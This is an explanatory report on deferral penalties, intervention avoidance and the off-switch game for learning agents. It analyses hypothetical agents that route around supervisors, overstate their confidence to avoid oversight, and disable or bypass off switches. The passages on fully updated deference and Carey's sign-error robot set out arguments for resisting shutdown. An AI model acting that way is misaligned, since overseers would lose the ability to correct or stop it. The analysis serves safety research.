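The standards body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3, a person in the car must be ready to take over when the system alerts them. At Level 4, the system must reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself if it cannot continue. This can mean leaving the traffic lane or stopping in it, so a car can meet the definition while blocking a road.

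UN Regulation No. 157 requires an automated lane-keeping system to keep driving after it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must bring the car to a stop, normally starting no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The operator in Tempe had 0.2 seconds of warning, though Uber was testing a system intended for Level 4, and no federal safety standard for automated driving applied.

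California's Public Utilities Commission requires companies to report stops of 120 seconds or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, but this rule doesn't limit how long a car can wait. A state law, AB 1777, required companies from July 2026 to run a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. KQED reports that one of the city's emergency dispatchers had spent 53 minutes on hold during the power cut. The 30-second limit applies to these calls, not to a car's wait for an operator.

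## What the penalty does to the agent's incentives

A self-driving car can make fewer requests for help by getting better at crossing dark junctions or taking routes that avoid them. A penalty on each request rewards both equally. It trains the agent to avoid the penalty, and learning the limits of its own ability is only one way to do that.

### Steering round the places where help is needed

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a customer in 10 steps across a busy yard or in 30 steps round the outside. Its reward is 1 for a delivery, −1 for a collision and −0.01 for each step. The robot crosses the yard safely 70% of the time alone and every time with a person's help, and it never collides on the long route. It can cross alone, call the person for help crossing and take a penalty of $c$, or go the long way round.

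| Plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Cross the yard alone | $0.70 - 0.30 - 0.10 = 0.30$ |
| Cross with help | $1 - 0.10 - c = 0.90 - c$ |
| Go round | $1 - 0.30 = 0.70$ |

The robot should call if the penalty $c$ is below 0.2 and go round if it is higher. Raising $c$ from 0.19 to 0.21 changes the best policy from one call per delivery to none, although the robot is no better at crossing the yard.

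The detour is desirable if the penalty matches the real burden on the person and the reward covers everything that matters about the long route. But suppose the long route crosses a flower bed that the reward leaves out. The robot then damages the flowers on every delivery and never reaches the place where it would have asked for help, so the deferral rate falls, which looks like progress to the designer. Starting some test runs in the yard would show whether the robot has learned to cross it.

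This is mainly a risk when an agent learns the task and the deferral policy together. The household robot's navigation model was frozen, so it could not learn to plan routes that avoid the penalty.

Agents also learn to avoid help they did not request. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained agents in Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft. A simulated supervisor stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An existing method, RLIF, penalised the agent for each intervention and gave it no reward for landing, so the agent learned to stay away from the ground.

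Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the supervisor intervenes whenever the agent departs from the best action, only the best policy avoids every intervention. But if the supervisor blocks only one bad action in one state, many policies avoid intervention without completing the task.

Pronovost and colleagues therefore started from an earlier policy $\pi_0$ that already contained some information about the task, and penalised departures from it. Their agent maximises

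$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\Big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones and $\omega$ sets the weight of that difference. This agent learned to land. It also did better than RLIF in other simulated tasks, especially when the interventions gave little information about the task. The remedy depends on what the earlier policy knows. When the researchers started from one that had itself learned only from interventions and succeeded about half the time, further training hardly changed its success rate.

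An agent that can ask for help usually earns a task reward as well, so it can't do well by just hovering. But the task reward only discourages the kinds of harm it covers, so the agent still damages the flower bed, which the reward leaves out.

How an agent responds when a supervisor overrides its actions can depend on its learning algorithm. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) found that some algorithms ignore the overrides, while others learn to avoid those that reduce reward. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), Q-learning ignores them because it estimates values as if the agent's best action will always follow. An agent trained with one version of SARSA, a related algorithm, takes later overrides into account and tries to disable the off switch. A penalty for deferring still affects Q-learning, because the penalty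 is part of the reward it maximises.

### One price for two purposes

When the fallback is a larger model, the penalty usually represents the cost of computing, not the harm an error does. Suppose a coding agent can pay \$0.02 for a larger model to take a step. If the agent takes steps of this kind itself, one in 100,000 deletes a customer's database, a loss of \$1 million, while the larger model never makes this mistake. Acting alone has an expected loss of \$10 per step, so the agent should call the larger model every time.

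The agent will probably learn not to defer on these steps. If training includes 22,400 of them, the number of task attempts used to train EdgeWise, there is an 80% chance that none of them deletes anything. The agent is then right every time in training, so $p = 1$ and the gain from deferring, $(q-p)(1+L)$, is at most zero. With any penalty above zero, the agent therefore learns to act alone.

Changing the numbers in the reward can't fix this. A lower penalty would produce more calls on steps where the agent makes ordinary mistakes, but none on these steps. A larger $L$ would have no effect because it is multiplied by zero. Detecting unfamiliar situations would not help either, because nothing about these steps is unfamiliar. Plaut says his research programme, which is about distribution shift, does not cover failures that were possible in training but too rare for anyone to see.

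A penalty meant to save money can also directly reduce safety. For example, deducting reward for unnecessary calls to the fallback brought back many of the voice assistant's invented facts.

### Separate charges, limits and budgets

A designer can set separate penalties for causing harm and asking for help. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) does this in a model with two players. At each step, an agent chooses to act or ask, and at the same time a human chooses to trust or oversee it. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Both players lose 50 points for an unsafe action, 0.1 when the agent asks and 0.1 when the human oversees. Ignoring effects on later steps, asking is therefore worthwhile if it prevents an unsafe action with a probability above $0.2/50$, or 0.4%.

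A test of this idea placed lava on a grid, across the route a fixed navigation policy had already learned. The simulated human knew nothing about the goal and, when overseeing, picked a random move that avoided the lava. Over training, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28.2%. But the lava was present while the players learned when to ask, and the designers had specified which actions were unsafe. The result supports separate penalties for known hazards but does not solve the deleted database example.

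A stricter approach limits the probability of an error and minimises deferrals within that limit. For a limit of zero, Overman and Bayati prove that if the two players have any way to avoid unsafe actions with certainty, then one such way requires the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight by changing only its own policy without giving up safety.

Checking that an agent stays within an error limit is harder. After $n$ independent steps without an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error probability is about $3/n$. Showing at that confidence level that an agent meets a limit of one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 error-free steps, in conditions like those the agent will meet in use.

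A fixed budget of calls removes the penalty for each one. With one free call per delivery, the robot would cross the yard with help instead of going round. But when calls are scarce, using one now can mean going without later. Suppose the robot has ten calls for thirty deliveries, and roadworks will close the long route for the last five. On those five, a call raises the expected reward from 0.30 to 0.90, a gain of 0.60, compared with 0.20 on an ordinary day, so the robot should save five calls for them. If it considers only the immediate gain, it will use all ten in the first ten deliveries. The BabyAI agent that Shihab and colleagues tested similarly used nearly all its calls before the goal moved.

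A budget limits the agent's total use of the fallback but doesn't make the agent reserve its calls for the most serious errors. The reward still has to include the harm those errors cause, and training has to include examples of that harm.

### Agents that misreport their uncertainty

The penalty can also give an agent a reason to overstate its confidence. Suppose a model is right on 75% of a set of questions and its fallback is right on 90%. A right answer earns a reward of 1, and calling the fallback incurs a penalty of 0.2. For safety, the designer also requires a call whenever the model's stated confidence is below 0.80. If the model states 0.75, it must call and earns 0.70 on average. If it states 0.80, it can answer alone and earns 0.75 on average. If the designer also scored stated confidence as RLCR does, whether or not the model calls, the exaggeration would lower the average reward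 by only 0.0025. Training would therefore favour exaggeration even in a model with no hidden aims.

An agent with aims of its own would have a stronger reason to misreport. If it expected the fallback to block its plans, it would do better to report confidence and act. In Overman and Bayati's game, this would let it escape oversight completely, because the human can't intervene unless the agent asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what makes an agent ask voluntarily.

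They also prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains by acting instead of asking can't make the human worse off by doing so. The conditions are simplest to meet when the agent and the human have the same reward, but then their interests never conflict. If each one's reward can differ from a shared one by up to $\kappa$ per step, the human can lose up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. With $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 4 points, or 40 times the penalty for asking.

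Plaut agrees that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. But he intends the method as part of training, including any training that continues after deployment, not as a monitor for catching misaligned agents. The designer would make the agent uncertain about its true objective, so that it has a reason to ask for help.

This reply works only if training gives the agent that uncertainty before it develops conflicting aims. This also means that a trained agent's low deferral rate is poor evidence that the agent is safe. Checks for misalignment need to work without the agent's cooperation.

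*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) points out that the standard model of an agent learning a person's preferences leaves out what the agent knows that the person doesn't. It proposes a game in which only the person knows her preferences and only the agent knows how good its proposals are likely to be.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) shows how uncertainty about the objective can give an agent a reason to defer. A robot wants to do what is best for a human but doesn't know whether a particular action would benefit them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0, and waiting carries no penalty.

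Suppose the action is worth $+10$ with probability 0.6 and $-10$ otherwise. Acting at once earns 2 on average. A human who never misjudges an action allows it only when it is good, so deferring earns $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. If the human misjudges one action in five, she allows 80% of good actions and 20% of bad ones. Deferring then earns $4.8 - 0.8 = 4$, which is still more than acting at once.

More generally, let $p$ be the probability that the action is good and $a$ the probability that the human judges it correctly. The expected rewards are

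$$\text{act: } 10(2p-1), \qquad \text{defer: } 10(p+a-1).$$

Deferring beats acting by $10(a-p)$, so the robot should let the human decide as long as her reliability, $a$, exceeds $p$, the robot's estimate of the probability that the action is good. An agent deciding whether to defer to an expert makes the same kind of comparison. With a penalty $c$ for deferring, the robot should defer only if $a-p > c/10$.

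Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never gains by bypassing a faultless human. But if the robot is certain what the action is worth, waiting for the human's decision is best only if the human is faultless. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is certain what it should do and the toddler would be a poor judge of its driving, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

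They also model a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, allowing an action worth $U$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human. If she misjudges one action in five when 10 points are at stake, she misjudges only one in 65 when 30 points are at stake. The robot should then keep deferring until it is more than 98% confident. Under this model, deference lasts longest where mistakes matter most, but a person who panics in emergencies would not fit it.

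A designer could try to preserve deference by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this gave the robot a stronger reason to defer but made it less useful, and the loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the agent has learned what it needs

As the robot learns what the human wants, it has less reason to defer. At $p = 0.99$, acting earns 9.8 and deferring to a human who errs one time in five earns 7.9, so the robot does better by ignoring the off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result for a human with limited rationality, showing that the robot will leave the off switch working only if it is uncertain.

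If 0.99 is the true probability, the human also benefits when the robot stops asking, because she would have blocked a fifth of its good actions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this decline in obedience is desirable, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a flaw, as Ryan Carey argues.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that the prospect of learning can undermine deference before the agent has learned anything. The agent could avoid being shut down, study people until it knew enough, and act on what it had learned. Suppose the robot with $p = 0.6$ could investigate the action by itself and reach the right verdict 99% of the time. It would earn $10(0.6+0.99-1) = 5.9$, compared with 4 from deferring to the fallible human, so it would have a reason to bypass her while it is still very uncertain.

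*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes this objection to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised it in response to work by Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues had acknowledged part of the problem. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. They write that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

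One reply is that such an agent does no harm if its investigation leads it to the person's real preferences, because it is right to take an action that it correctly concludes she would want. Arbital accepts that starting beliefs that reliably led an agent to those preferences would remove much of the need for an off switch, but says that as of 2017 nobody had formally specified any that survived criticism. The disagreement is therefore about whether designers can give an agent such starting beliefs.

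### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

Suppose the robot is 99% sure that an action is good, but actions like this are good only half the time. Acting earns 0 on average, and deferring to the fallible human earns 3. Because the robot relies on its 99% estimate, it calculates 9.8 for acting and 7.9 for deferring, so it acts even though deferring would earn more.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a programming error of this kind. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or $-50$. The human knows which and can give the robot orders. In 10% of cases, a reversed sign makes the robot believe that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders.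 It therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative and the human would do better without the robot.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. If the designer hard-codes obedience to that command, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys the order. This earns 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the only place where the human can stop it if it can, just as the delivery robot went round the yard.

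Carey then considers changing the reward. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot switch itself off. Compensating the robot with exactly the reward it would expect from carrying on works if bypassing the switch would leave it slightly worse off, but fails if bypassing the switch would leave it slightly better off.

*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which an agent in this framework shuts down as it should. Two of these conditions are that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed. The second fails whenever the human can see something the agent can't, such as the ambulance missing from the car's inputs.

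Carey proposes a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The agent must also have no incentive to remove or evade the module. Carey thinks such systems are feasible but does not construct one.

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a separate objective instead of deriving it from the agent's uncertainty. The agent has five objectives, including deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness and task reward. Deference has enough weight that no amount of task reward can outweigh it. This agent would keep deferring after it had learned what people want, and it would have a reason to report its uncertainty honestly. But the proofs apply only to an agent that actually has these objectives in this order. A sign error in the deference objective could do as much damage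 as the one in Carey's example.
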